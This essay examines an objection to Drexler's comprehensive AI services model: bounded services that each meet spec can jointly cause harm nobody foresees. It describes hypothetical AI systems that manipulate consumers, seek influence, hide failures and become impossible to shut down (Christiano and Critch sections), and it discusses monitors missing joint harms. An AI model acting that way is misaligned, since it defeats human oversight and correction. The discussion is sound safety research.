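# The whole-system consequence gap as an objection to comprehensive AI services

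## What are comprehensive AI services, and what does the objection say?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of general artificial intelligence in which a large and growing number of AI systems, each with a limited task, together do everything people might want an all-purpose AI to do, eventually at a level well beyond human ability. No single system needs to be generally intelligent. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The report grew out of documents he had been sharing since late 2016, largely in response to discussions among people who work on AI safety.

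Many of those people had a different machine in mind. I. J. Good suggested in 1966 that a sufficiently clever machine could design a cleverer one, and so on. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what might go wrong if the result were a single system with far-reaching goals and more ability than the people trying to control it. Drexler agrees that such a system could be catastrophic, but he claims that nobody needs it, because something close to ordinary engineering can deliver the same abilities in separate pieces.

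### Services and their bounds

The separate pieces are services. Drexler uses the word for a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI safety, uses it for the system itself, defining an AI service as an AI system that performs a task within set limits on what it delivers, the resources it uses and the time it takes. The wiki's definition is more useful because it describes what engineers build and test.

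A task's bounds matter more than the narrowness of its subject. Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked in a conversation around 1990 that a system could pursue the seemingly narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess by converting every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The goal allows this because "best possible" puts no limit on effort. Bostrom generalised the point, arguing that a wide range of final goals would give a system reason to preserve itself, protect its goals from change, become more intelligent, develop better technology and acquire resources.

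Drexler answers that these subgoals help only a system whose goals extend into the indefinite future. A system that has to return one translated sentence within a second or so, using a fixed amount of computing, gains nothing by acquiring a data centre. The attempt would waste resources that its developers are trying to save. He argues that more intelligence does not change this, because any level of intelligence can be applied to a bounded task.

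Services can still be capable and active. A self-driving car perceives, plans and acts, and most people would call it an agent, but its job ends when it delivers a passenger to a chosen address. The term as used on LessWrong also covers agents that developers train by reward on tasks with a definite end. The distinction that matters to Drexler is therefore between bounded tasks and open-ended goals.

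Drexler's favourite example of a bounded task is translation. A translation system takes in a text and gives back a text, but to do this really well it needs an enormous amount of knowledge about sport, chemistry, law, and why people say things they don't mean. Systems of the period already showed the beginnings of such knowledge. Google's researchers had trained a translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a later version handled twelve language pairs in one model of 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), no more than the model for a single pair had used. The later model encoded sentences with the same meaning similarly even when they were in different languages, which suggests that it was representing something like meaning and not just matching words. Drexler argues that a translator with superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and engineering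 would still turn one text into another.

So a service may contain a great deal of knowledge and still have a narrow task. For the objection, the same example has a less comfortable side. A translator with an excellent grasp of chemistry will render a recipe for a toxin accurately. Who will read the translation, and what they will do with it, is no part of the task. The knowledge that would help to answer those questions may be in there somewhere, but a world model, meaning a representation from which a system can predict what would follow from an action, is of little use for foreseeing harm unless something puts the question to it. (Drexler expects efficient training to strip out modelling that the task does not need, so the relevant part may be missing altogether.)

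### How the pool becomes comprehensive

AI services are "comprehensive" when they include the service of developing new services. Without it, even a long list of translators, route planners and theorem provers would not amount to general intelligence, because someone would always turn up with a new task. Drexler says that the C in CAIS is in effect equivalent to the G in AGI, artificial general intelligence. He means this quite literally, because he takes general intelligence to be a general ability to develop new capabilities on request, whether or not that ability sits inside one machine.

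To develop a service, some system has to interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, build and test the product, monitor it in use, collect complaints and issue an upgrade. Each of these tasks has an end, so in principle each can be a bounded service too. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and services as tiles laid over it. A request that lands on a tile gets an immediate answer, while one that falls into a gap goes to a slower and more expensive service, which makes a new tile to fit. If that fails, the request goes on to systems that do AI research proper. The services that build services are themselves built by other services, a regress that Drexler describes as "loopy, not infinite". He also calls the coverage "asymptotically" comprehensive, meaning that the pool of services approaches full coverage, but he sets no date for reaching it.

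Most useful requests need several services, so a coordinating service selects other services and combines their work. Drexler sees this pattern at every scale. On a small scale, one translation system from 2017 contained a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. On a large scale, he sketches a service for engineering design in which one part talks with the customer about what to build, another turns the conversation into a technical specification, and a third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. A library keeps earlier results for reuse. The customer sees a single helpful designer, but the service is a hierarchy in which most components are clients of the components below them and servers to those above.

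From the outside, then, a mature pool might be hard to tell apart from the unified agent it was meant to replace. A unified agent, which Drexler calls an "AGI agent", is a single AI system that plans and acts in pursuit of open-ended goals in the world. Both designs must contain the same functions, since a unified agent that can learn engineering needs the equivalent of all the parts just listed. In the unified agent these functions are hidden inside one system that also has goals and may rewrite itself, whereas in the pool they are separate and exposed. Developers can therefore test a component of the pool by itself, withhold information from it or replace it. A client who distrusts one service can also put the same question to its competitor. Drexler treats this as a real structural difference, and anyone who models the pool as one big agent has to assume that clients lack this option.

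Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and a pool of services that can build anything can build a unified agent for whoever asks. He thinks someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then the world will have very capable services to contain it with.

Drexler is open that his model both describes and recommends. It describes how AI was developing when he wrote, with separate systems for separate tasks and growing automation of AI research itself (this was before general language models took over many of those tasks). It also recommends that developers deliberately keep to this pattern, because he thinks it safer. He considers it fortunate that the description and the recommendation match, since people adopt safety measures more readily when these fit the way development is already going. But an objection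 can affect the two differently. Saying that the pool as described lacks some important component amounts to predicting that companies will neglect to build it. If the recommended pool lacks the component, the designer can try adding it, and the question becomes whether the addition would work and what else it would introduce.

### The objection

The objection starts from the feature that is supposed to make services safe, which is that developers train and test each one for its own task. Each service also has off-task effects, which its objective neither rewards nor penalises. The pool of services has joint effects, which depend on what several services do together and which nobody could identify by inspecting any one of them, however carefully. Harm can build up in both ways while every service performs exactly to specification. Coordinating services do not automatically help, because their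 task is to meet the request in front of them. A service asked to coordinate the building of a bridge, for example, has not been asked to study what all the bridges, lorries and ports will do to the region. Unless somebody deliberately adds a component to model the combined effects of all the services, the pool has none. A unified agent, for all its dangers, must predict what its actions will do to the world, because its goals are about the world. Getting rid of the agent's goals may also remove this overview, and its absence is the whole-system consequence gap.

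No single author has made the objection in this form. Its parts come from several writers, some more sympathetic to Drexler than others, and "whole-system consequence gap" is a descriptive label that none of them coined. Drexler himself supplies some of the parts. He expects unintended and perverse interactions among services to be routine, and he says that keeping to the services model does not guarantee good outcomes. He also calls for further study of the conditions under which linked services might start to behave like an agent. That last worry is related to the objection but distinct from it, because a pool of services could do serious damage without ever resembling an agent if many sensible local decisions add up badly.

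### Forecasting, judging and stopping

Being "responsible for consequences" in the pool involves at least three jobs, though critics and defenders alike can treat it as one. An invented case helps to distinguish them. Suppose two hundred farms lie above the same underground reservoir, and each hires an irrigation service to grow a good crop at low cost. Every service works well, but over several years the combined pumping lowers the water table until the wells of a nearby village run dry.

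Forecasting would have meant predicting how far all the pumping combined would lower the water table. That is a factual question, though possibly a very hard one, and no farm could have answered it from its own data. Judging would have meant deciding whether the harvest justified the dry wells, or what compensation would make them acceptable. Even a perfect hydrological model would not settle this, and farmers and villagers may well disagree about it. Stopping would have meant having the power to shut off the pumps and using it before the damage was done. The electricity company might have that power without knowing about the reservoir.

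Any one of these jobs can go undone even when the others are done well. A forecast may be accurate, but nobody with authority reads it. A conscientious official may review the two hundred irrigation plans one at a time and approve them all because no single plan does noticeable harm. A switch offers no protection if the person beside it has no reason to use it, and that person might also act on a bad forecast and ruin the crop needlessly.

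Drexler draws much of this division himself, although he does not use it to answer the objection. His list of possible predictive services includes models that predict the outcome of an action, given the present state of things, and other models that predict whether people would approve of an outcome. He points out that these are distinct tasks. A model of approval may therefore assess the openly intended consequences of a plan quite well but miss side effects that nobody foresaw. On stopping, he describes AI systems that watch the plans and actions of other systems and either warn of problems or intervene to prevent them. Warning and intervening need different powers, and a service that can only warn depends on someone else to act in time.

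The jobs also have different requirements. Forecasting requires data from the whole pool, which competing firms may not want to share. Judging requires some standing to speak for the people affected, which better prediction alone will not provide. Stopping requires control over systems that belong to other people. A single component that predicted what the whole pool would do, ranked the possible outcomes and acted on the ranking would be convenient, but it would begin to look rather like a unified agent.

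## How can services that each do their job cause harm that none of them foresees?

Four premises and a conclusion are enough to state the objection:

1. Developers optimise each service for a bounded task, and this tends to remove any capacity the service had for modelling effects outside that task.
2. Some harms are joint effects, and a check on any one service can miss them.
3. To prevent such a harm beforehand, other than by luck, somebody or something has to model the services in combination.
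4. No component of the pool has that job unless somebody deliberately gives it one.
5. So every service in the pool can meet its specification while the pool as a whole does serious harm that no part of it foresees.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Drexler supplies premise 1 himself, premise 2 needs only one sound example, and premise 3 does little more than state what foresight involves. Premise 4 is a claim about what people will bother to build. The pool could develop a service to study the combined effects of all the others, but somebody has to request it, and a client who wants a field watered has no particular reason to request it or pay for it.

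### What efficient training leaves out

Drexler uses premise 1 to argue that stronger optimisation does not always make an AI system more dangerous. If a task is limited in space, time and scope, remote and long-term effects "contribute no value" to the objective, so optimising for that objective does not favour them. The same is true of nearby effects that fall outside the task.

He also argues that putting a price on computing can make perverse plans less likely, meaning plans that reach their goal by an unexpected mechanism with surprising side effects. Capacity that the task does not need still uses computing, so if developers put a price on it, strong optimisation will remove off-task inference, modelling and planning. Developers can deliberately set this price above the market rate to keep the system lean. A system without spare capacity for planning would struggle to come up with a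 perverse plan.

As a defence against perverse plans, this seems sound. But ordinary plans have side effects too. If an effect adds nothing to the objective, then nothing steers the service towards it, and nothing steers the service away from it either. The capacity needed to devise a perverse plan overlaps with the capacity needed to notice that an innocent plan will turn out badly, and cost-sensitive training removes both. (A service built on a large general-purpose model may keep plenty of off-task knowledge. The argument then needs only the weaker claim that the task never puts this knowledge to use.)

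Drexler qualifies this by noting that an objective can also penalise unintended effects that matter to people, in which case stronger optimisation will reduce them. It seems that a developer can penalise an effect even if the service does not model it. Training that penalises water use will produce an irrigation service that habitually uses less water, whether or not anything inside it represents an aquifer. But somebody has to set the penalty, and to set it correctly they have to know what happens to the water.

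*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a system for reducing harm that robots cause together. In one example, robots move large shelves in a warehouse. Any robot by itself is harmless, but several at once can block a narrow corridor that people need to use, and the robots' models don't include this effect. Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central monitor then calculates a penalty for the combined plans, another component divides the penalty among the robots, and each robot plans again, putting its task first and the penalty second. The paper reports that this reduces side effects in simulation and with real mobile robots.

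However, Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that the monitor already has a model of the side effects, either built in by its designers or learned from human feedback. The robots don't need a model of the corridor because the monitor has one. The penalties are also based on the robots' original plans, so when the robots change their plans, side effects may persist in situations that the penalties don't cover. Rustagi and Saisubramanian train a predictor to fill this gap. Penalizing side effects can therefore make up for what premise 1 takes away, but only if somebody has already made premise 4 false.

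### Twelve irrigation services

Suppose twelve farms share an underground reservoir, or aquifer, that refills by 100 units a year and holds a reserve of another 200. Each farm's irrigation service draws 10 units a year. Before starting, every service passes a check that its own draw is no more than the aquifer can replace, since 10 is far below 100. Together they draw 120, so the reserve shrinks by 20 a year and is gone after ten years. From then on, the fields need 120 units a year but only 100 are available.

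A quota of 8 units per service would solve the problem. The twelve services would draw 96 units in total, and each could obey the quota without knowing anything about the aquifer. But whoever sets the quota has to know the refill rate and the number of services. If a thirteenth farm joins at the same quota, the total rises to 104, and someone has to recalculate the quota.

A stricter check would not solve the problem either. Suppose the inspector assesses each service with the other eleven running. Eleven services draw 110 units, so the reserve would last twenty years, and adding the twelfth cuts that to ten years. Any of the services could be counted as the twelfth, so the inspector has the same grounds for rejecting each one, even though the aquifer could support ten of them indefinitely.

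### Three services and ninety patients

In the aquifer, the draws add up, but other harms occur only when the outputs of several services are combined. Suppose three services publish information about a town. One lists hospital admissions by time of arrival and diagnosis, with no names or addresses. Another lists the address of each ambulance call and the time the patient reached hospital. The third is a directory of who lives where. Anybody with all three can match a diagnosis to a time, the time to an address, and the address to a name. Say this exposes the diagnoses of 90 people. If any one of the three services were missing, nobody would be exposed.

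If a tester examines each service with the other two absent, each exposes nobody. With the other two present, each service raises the number of exposed patients from 0 to 90, and so accounts for all of the harm. These three increases add up to 270, although there are only 90 patients. The arithmetic is correct, because the first test measures what a service would do by itself, while the second measures what would change if somebody withdrew it now.

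Testing with everything else present can also fail, although it looks like the safer rule. Suppose a competitor launches a second directory with the same names. Withdrawing only one directory now protects nobody, because the other still completes the chain. Each directory therefore scores zero, although withdrawing both would protect all 90 patients.

Here is how much harm one service accounts for under different comparisons, leaving out the second directory:

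| Comparison | Aquifer (20 units overdrawn a year) | Records (90 patients exposed) |
|---|---|---|
| All other services absent | 0 | 0 |
| All other services present | 10 | 90 |
| In order of arrival | 0 for each of the first ten, 10 for each of the last two | 0 for each of the first two, 90 for the last |
| Equal shares | about 1.7 | 30 |

Researchers working on single agents have already run into this problem. To penalise a side effect, a designer needs a baseline to measure it against. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes the usual candidates as the state of the world when the agent started, the state it would be in if the agent had never acted, and the state that would result if the agent did nothing at the present step. In the aquifer example, only the starting state counts the whole loss against each service, and it does so by including the effects of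 droughts and of other services' pumping.

A service trained under such a charge would have a reason to interfere with the neighbours' pumps. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) identifies interference as one of several bad incentives that a poor choice of baseline or measure can create. Its method computes the baseline with a simulator of the environment, which is reasonable to have for a small test world. For the twelve farms, the simulator would have to model the other farms and the aquifer, and the pool has no such model.

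Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no test of individual services can approve both members of a pair exactly when the pair is safe. They imagine senders, each of which transmits a fixed number and stops, and receivers, each of which does something dangerous if it receives its own number and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone. Suppose an inspector wants a list of approved services such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on the list. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both must be on the list. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are also safe together, so they must be on it too. But then sender 1 and receiver 1 are both on the list, and they are dangerous together.

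The agents in this proof are contrived, but the proof only requires that such agents could exist. It rules out a list that admits every safe pair and no dangerous one. An inspector could still keep every pair safe by refusing to approve any receivers, but this would ban many harmless combinations. The quota of 8 units is similarly cautious, leaving 4 units a year unused. Conservative limits on individual services are therefore an option, but somebody has to decide how conservative to be, and that again depends on what the other services are doing.

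The way services are connected can also affect the outcome. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of language models can give dramatically different outputs when the same models take turns in a different order. If this holds generally, an inspector would need to know how the services are connected as well as which services are in the system.

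### Parfit on harm that people do together

Derek Parfit (1984) applied much the same reasoning to people in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. One of the mistakes is to think that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act can count. In his simplest counterexample, which resembles the case of the two directories, two people shoot a third, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person made a difference to whether he died. Anyone who looks only at single acts has to conclude that neither did wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argues that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

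He also rejects equal shares. Suppose four people are all needed to work a lift that will save a hundred trapped miners, and nobody can replace them. One of the four could instead save fifty other people alone. If she credits herself with a quarter of the hundred, she will think that fifty beats twenty-five and leave, and the hundred will die. She should count all hundred lives. The same reasoning supports the odd-looking 90 in the table. That figure would be a bad basis for dividing up a fine, but a regulator deciding whether to withdraw the directory should use it if the other two services will carry on regardless, because 30 patients would understate what is at stake.

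Rustagi and Saisubramanian do need to divide the penalty among agents, and their formula makes the shares add up to the actual penalty. It assigns 30 patients to each of the three services. But it also assigns a share, though a smaller one, to an agent that could not have reduced the harm. If the pool also contained a weather service with no part in the leak, the formula would assign it about 13 of the 90 patients.

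Parfit's account of who causes a harm does not identify which of the twelve services drained the aquifer. He says that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it had they all acted differently, which keeps bystanders out. But the draw would have matched the refill if any two services had stayed off, so each of the 66 possible pairs is a smallest group. Parfit meets the same difficulty when five people stand on a rescue platform that needs four, and in such cases he turns to what each person knew or had reason to believe.

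His fishermen are the closest match to the farms. Many people fish the same lake, and each can catch more by not holding back, which harms each of the others only trivially. They all think that trivial effects do not count, so nobody holds back, and within a few seasons they cannot feed their children. The same thing happens to the aquifer if the services are small enough. If 1,200 services draw 0.1 units each, the total is still 120, and removing one service extends the reserve's ten-year life by only about 18 days. An inspector who ignores differences of less than a month would approve each of the 1,200.

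Unlike Parfit's fishermen, the services could not use his remedy. He thinks the fishermen would escape disaster if they knew the facts, cared enough about one another and stopped dismissing trivial effects. He wants people to ask whether what they are about to do belongs to a set of acts that will together harm others. A person can ask this and find out. By premise 1, a service optimised for its own field has neither the data nor the capacity to answer, and good intentions, if it could have any, would not help.

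The remaining option is what Parfit calls a political solution, which changes the situation instead of the people in it, for example by making overuse impossible or penalising it. He points out that such a solution is itself a public good. Everybody benefits whether or not they helped bring it about, so in most large groups each person does better by leaving the work to somebody else. This is probably the best argument for premise 4. The premise seems weakest in a well-organised democracy, where Parfit thinks the problem may be small because voters who understand the dilemma can vote for a solution. He considers the problem much harder among nations, which have no government above them. A pool of services spanning many countries would be closer to the case of nations.

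### Many low-impact systems at once

The reference that Drexler gives for reducing an AI's unintended effects is to Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They propose giving an AI the objective

U = u − μR

where u rewards the task up to some ceiling, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The baseline is a world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. One version of R uses millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It takes every possible combination of their values and asks how much more or less likely that combination becomes if the AI is on. The largest such difference is the penalty. The hope is that an AI could not do anything drastic without disturbing some of these quantities.

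This is hard to reconcile with premise 1, because the AI is supposed to calculate R itself from its own probability estimates. A service that cannot do off-task modelling could not calculate R. Drexler could reply that developers would work out the charges while they train the service, and that seems fair. But then the developers would need the model, which puts them in the same position as the monitor in the warehouse.

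Even a well-calculated R covers only one system. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a series of AIs could have a large impact together even if each has a low impact alone. Their remedy is to make each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. They call this a "patch" and say it does not prove that no further problems remain. Indifference may well prevent one AI from planning around what another will do, but it is hard to see how it would help the aquifer, where no service relies on another. An irrigation service that calculates its impact as if the other eleven did not exist will find that it draws 10 units out of 100, and will keep drawing them.

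Armstrong and Levinstein show that joint effects can also be useful. They imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. They therefore split the task between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate, but her goal counts only what happens in worlds where Bob is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses because it has no vertical coordinate, so her answer has hardly any impact and her goal permits her to give it. Bob does the same with the vertical coordinate, counting only worlds where Alice is off. Both are in fact switched on, so the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

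As with the hospital records, the contributions have an effect only in combination, but here the effect is good. Alice and Bob's designers also know what the two coordinates are for, whereas the three publishers had no such overview. The method depends on keeping each AI unaware that the other is running. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AIs' behaviour is likely to become undefined if the two can observe each other. Services that constantly call on one another would be hard to keep unaware of each other. *Low impact agency* (2023), a later review, still finds serious problems in defining low impact, quite apart from implementing it.

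### How far the argument reaches

The examples of the aquifer and the hospital records show that joint harm is possible, but they are not evidence that it is likely. They are invented cases with convenient numbers, and many services will never interact in any way that matters. Joint effects can also be good, as the miners and the asteroid illustrate, and the premises don't establish which kind is more common.

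*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) reduces the hospital-records pattern to two capabilities, each safe alone, and a rule that gives anyone who has both a forbidden third. Spera grants that the underlying mathematics is old. He then examines 900 recorded runs in which AI systems used several tools, and finds that 42.6 per cent include a step that needed more than one earlier result together. The pattern therefore appears to be common in this sort of work, but he counted dependencies, which are usually harmless. In his own example of a trip to Paris, the flight booking needs both a price and a visa check. Some caution is also warranted because Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the methods he describes.

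The argument also doesn't show that joint harm is impossible to model. Modeling the aquifer takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Spera shows that when the dependencies are known, a checker can list the smallest dangerous combinations and then compare any proposed group of agents with that list. Compiling the list can take a great deal of computation, but the checker has to do it only once for a given set of dependencies.

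Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. If every agent has finite memory and running time, a verifier can in principle determine whether the whole system is safe by simulating it until it repeats itself, although the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of agents. They also distinguish what a monitor can compute from which records it can access. A flawless monitor attached to one agent could still miss a harm to which several agents each contribute a part, because it has only that agent's records. A monitor with every agent's records would face the same kind of problem as one monitoring a single agent, but in practice the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety checks.

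## Who has raised the objection, and what was answered?

Soon after Drexler published his report, two people on LessWrong debated a claim very close to premise 4. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, expected the pool to acquire protective services late, if at all. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written a summary of the report, thought people could add such services as they needed them. Both were discussing Drexler's model specifically. Other writers have described similar disasters in broader arguments, and their scenarios must be adapted before they count for or against a pool of services.

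### Dangerous services may come first

Dai's first argument, made in 2019, was that many services that increase risk could be narrow problem-solvers, while many that reduce it seem to need general reasoning. If so, the dangerous services would probably exist for some time before the protective ones did. To use an example that is not Dai's, a service that designs a cheaper pump mainly needs to know about pumps, but one that predicts what cheap pumps will do to a region has to reason about water, farming, prices and politics together, perhaps in circumstances that have no precedent.

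He was thinking especially of what he called human safety problems. People's values and judgement may fail them if AI quickly changes the conditions they are used to. A service that could warn of this would presumably have to understand people at least as well as it understood any technology.

Richard Ngo, another researcher, worried that a service trained to combine the others might become goal-directed, but he still suggested encouraging modular systems. Dai replied that a unified agent would be highly unsafe by default but that research might eventually make one safe, whereas he thought a pool of services was both unsafe and hard to make safe. He therefore opposed any push for the services model until people better understood the order in which services would arrive. He admitted that this order would be very hard to work out in advance, because services depend on one another as well as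 on new algorithms, ideas and computing power. He thought any verdict on the pool's safety would stay highly uncertain until very late. Ngo called the timing argument a good point and withdrew his suggestion.

Drexler's hope of containing dangerous agents also depends on timing, because people would need time to prepare defences before any such agent exists. Dai asked why they would have that time, since anyone with access to the services could connect a few of them into an agent or use them to design one. Shah suggested that such agents could be delayed because existing training methods produce systems that optimise over limited periods, and nobody quite knew how to get very long-term planning out of them. But he agreed that the question was crucial and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to oblige everyone to accept his view.

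Events have since weakened one part of Dai's case. He expected general reasoning to arrive late, but general-purpose language models became widely available within a few years. A model that can help design a pump can also discuss what pumping does to aquifers, though how reliably is uncertain. AI systems may therefore become able to reason about consequences at the same time as they become able to cause them. But somebody still has to ask for that reasoning, and Dai's second argument is about why they might not.

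### Someone else's job

Dai disliked Drexler's framing of the remaining danger as a question of what people might choose to do with their new capabilities. He preferred to ask how to design the combination of people and AI systems to minimize total risk. He feared that under Drexler's framing a developer could reason that AI services will be comprehensive anyway, so there is no point in holding back, and that worrying about the consequences is "someone else's job".

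This adds to Parfit's explanation that nobody supplies a public good because each person leaves the work to the others. Dai's developer may not notice that there is any work left to do. The pool is supposed to include a service for every task, so the developer has a reason to assume it includes one for this task and not check. Dai had some evidence that the matter was easy to overlook. By his account, Drexler had told him that the problems he raised were critically important, yet the final report, which is more than two hundred pages long, covered them in three short paragraphs.

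Shah found the services model encouraging on this point. Safety in this model already depends on services that test, monitor and attack other services, and on services that check whether people would approve of an objective. He thought that, if people acknowledged the problems, it would be fairly easy to add services that assess how disruptive a technology will be, whether a plan closes off later options, how uncertain human values are, and what blind spots people have.

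Dai asked how anyone would build such a service, such as the one that predicts disruption. Past cases are too few to train on, and the next technology may differ from all of them, so a narrow system could easily miss whatever was new. A general-purpose reasoner might do better. But he argued that if one existed, AI would already have created many risky technologies, and the reasoner could replace many of the narrow services, so the world would no longer match Drexler's model. He also didn't see how people would know whether to trust its answers.

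Shah admitted that he could not really say how to build it. He was extrapolating from the general pattern of progress, in which AI systems take on more and more complex tasks. He compared the pool to iterated amplification, a method that repeatedly splits a hard question into smaller ones until a basic system can answer them. The pool would resemble a shallow tree of these splits, with individual services at the bottom. Dai replied that the crucial protective services might then appear only high in the tree, or outside it, and that restricting access to the lower services in the meantime would be hard. Shah said that this seemed right and that he didn't think anyone was arguing against it.

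Shah's and Dai's final positions were fairly close. Shah had shown that a designer who recognises the gap can at least try to fill it, which matters for the pool of services that Drexler recommends. Dai was mostly predicting what developers will do if left to themselves, and whether they will recognise the gap is the point in dispute. He expects the missing services to be ones that forecast and judge. Stopping enters his argument only through the difficulty of keeping dangerous services out of people's hands.

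### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, considers what might happen if powerful AI spreads through society before anyone has learned to make it do what people really want. He did not aim the scenario at Drexler, but its first part resembles a pool of services because it consists of many learning systems, each of which gets better at something measurable.

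Christiano thinks that people already find measurable goals much easier to pursue than other goals, and that machine learning will widen the difference by searching enormous numbers of possible strategies. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice, for example, can try different messages and learn which ones work. If they instead want to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, no result comes back soon enough to learn from, so they have to understand why their advice would turn out well. Profit is another measurable goal, and it roughly reflects what a company does for its customers. But Christiano expects that pursuing it would eventually consist mostly of manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.

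The systems in this scenario fail to model what the measure was a proxy for. One persuasion service can mislead Bob on its own, so the harm begins as an off-task effect. It becomes a joint effect when millions of systems act similarly and together set the direction of society.

At first people fail mainly at judging. When they notice that a measure has gone wrong, they improve it and add restrictions. But as the system grows more complicated, these repairs become too hard for human reasoning, so people hand them to systems that learn by trial and error, which also need a measurable target. Informed people disagree about whether things are going badly, partly because almost everyone really is getting richer for a while. After that, nobody can stop it, because large attempts at reform run into the combined efforts of millions of optimisers, and any country that slows down soon falls behind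 economically and militarily.

The part about repair work is awkward for Shah. A service that rates plans for disruption has to learn from some rating, and if that rating is a poor stand-in for disruption, the pool will have one more component that optimizes for the wrong thing. Such a service might still work, but commissioning one is not enough.

Readers of the scenario offered several replies. One doubted that a world could stay half-controlled for long. If AI systems are fairly well aligned with what people want, people will use them to improve the rest and undo the damage, but if people have already lost the power to do so, they will keep losing control until they have almost none. Another pointed out that systems that learn by trial and error must cause visible trouble before they learn to hide it. Each public failure would prompt a correction and make people slower to adopt the next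 system, and the remaining mismatch might be no worse than under capitalism today.

Christiano later said he regards the catastrophic versions of this scenario as a form of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking is the main way the problem would become permanent. This limits how much support the objection can draw from him. Irrigation services that finish their tasks and stop have no reason to defend their position. A pool of only such services could drift far in a bad direction, but on his account something more would have to happen before people could no longer correct it.

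The second part of the post describes how training may also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. He grants, in favour of Drexler's design, that if developers avoid training a large system as a single whole, people will understand its reasoning better and influence-seeking may be less likely to emerge. But he thinks that once influence-seeking has emerged, it has more openings in a messy, distributed world.

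### The production web

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, tells a longer story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He too was writing about AI in general, but his story begins with software that Drexler would call a service. It studies a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their work. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Soon this "production web" needs nothing from any company outside it.

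Meanwhile the usual checks fail one after another. Banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawyers cannot prove harm under competition law, which is based on consumer welfare, because goods are plentiful and cheap. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too essential to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out.

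For most of Critch's story, nobody works out what all this production will do to those resources. People eventually make the forecast, but too late. Everybody believes it, and nobody seriously disputes that extinction would be bad, but they still fail to stop the production.

He then changes the details to see whether the ending changes. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments require companies to report regularly on what they spend, how the spending relates to their objectives, and how those objectives benefit society. This version is the most relevant to the objection because governments now ask for part of the missing overview. Some countries relax the rules to attract companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax theirs or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the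 web down, but the governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch calls what the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going. If a regulator corrects or closes one company, another takes over its business. Critch therefore wants to give every agent a strong preference against human extinction and to reduce the competitive pressure, and he suspects that both are necessary.

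Christiano described the final stage similarly on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk. He said that once people have made some collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have nothing else to fall back on, and the system could stop them from undoing the change. By then, almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would not want it undone.

It is less clear how much the production web counts against Drexler. The management software is a service, but the companies that use it are not. Critch describes their objective loosely as maximising production, which has no natural end, and Drexler singles out money-maximisers as a particularly difficult problem. There would be no such companies if every participant kept to bounded tasks, but companies with open-ended aims already exist, and they would probably be among the pool's biggest customers. Bounding the services does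 not limit demand for them, because a client can order another task each time a service finishes one and stops.

Christiano questioned whether competition could explain the disaster, since a company that faithfully served its shareholders would also automate fully, join the web and produce about as efficiently as its rivals. He asked at what point such a company would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests.

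One answer comes from the twelve farms, where each irrigation service faithfully serves its own farmer and the farmers still run short of water. The services would do better if they warned all twelve farmers and negotiated a limit on their behalf, and capable ones might be very good at this. But then somebody would have given them the job that is missing under premise 4. Another reader of Critch's post doubted that people would keep failing to coordinate for as long as the slow versions of the story require. Versions in which AI systems suddenly turn on people require much less of this failure. The doubt seems fair, although a group as small as twelve farms can fail to coordinate for ten years.

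### Box inversion

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a more abstract link between the two designs, which he calls the box inversion hypothesis. It holds that the problems theorists expect from one very powerful AI correspond roughly to problems that would arise in an ecosystem of AI services. In the traditional picture, the AI is in a box and people outside try to keep it there. In the inverted picture, people are in the box with AI services all around them, and they have to keep those services from encroaching on them.

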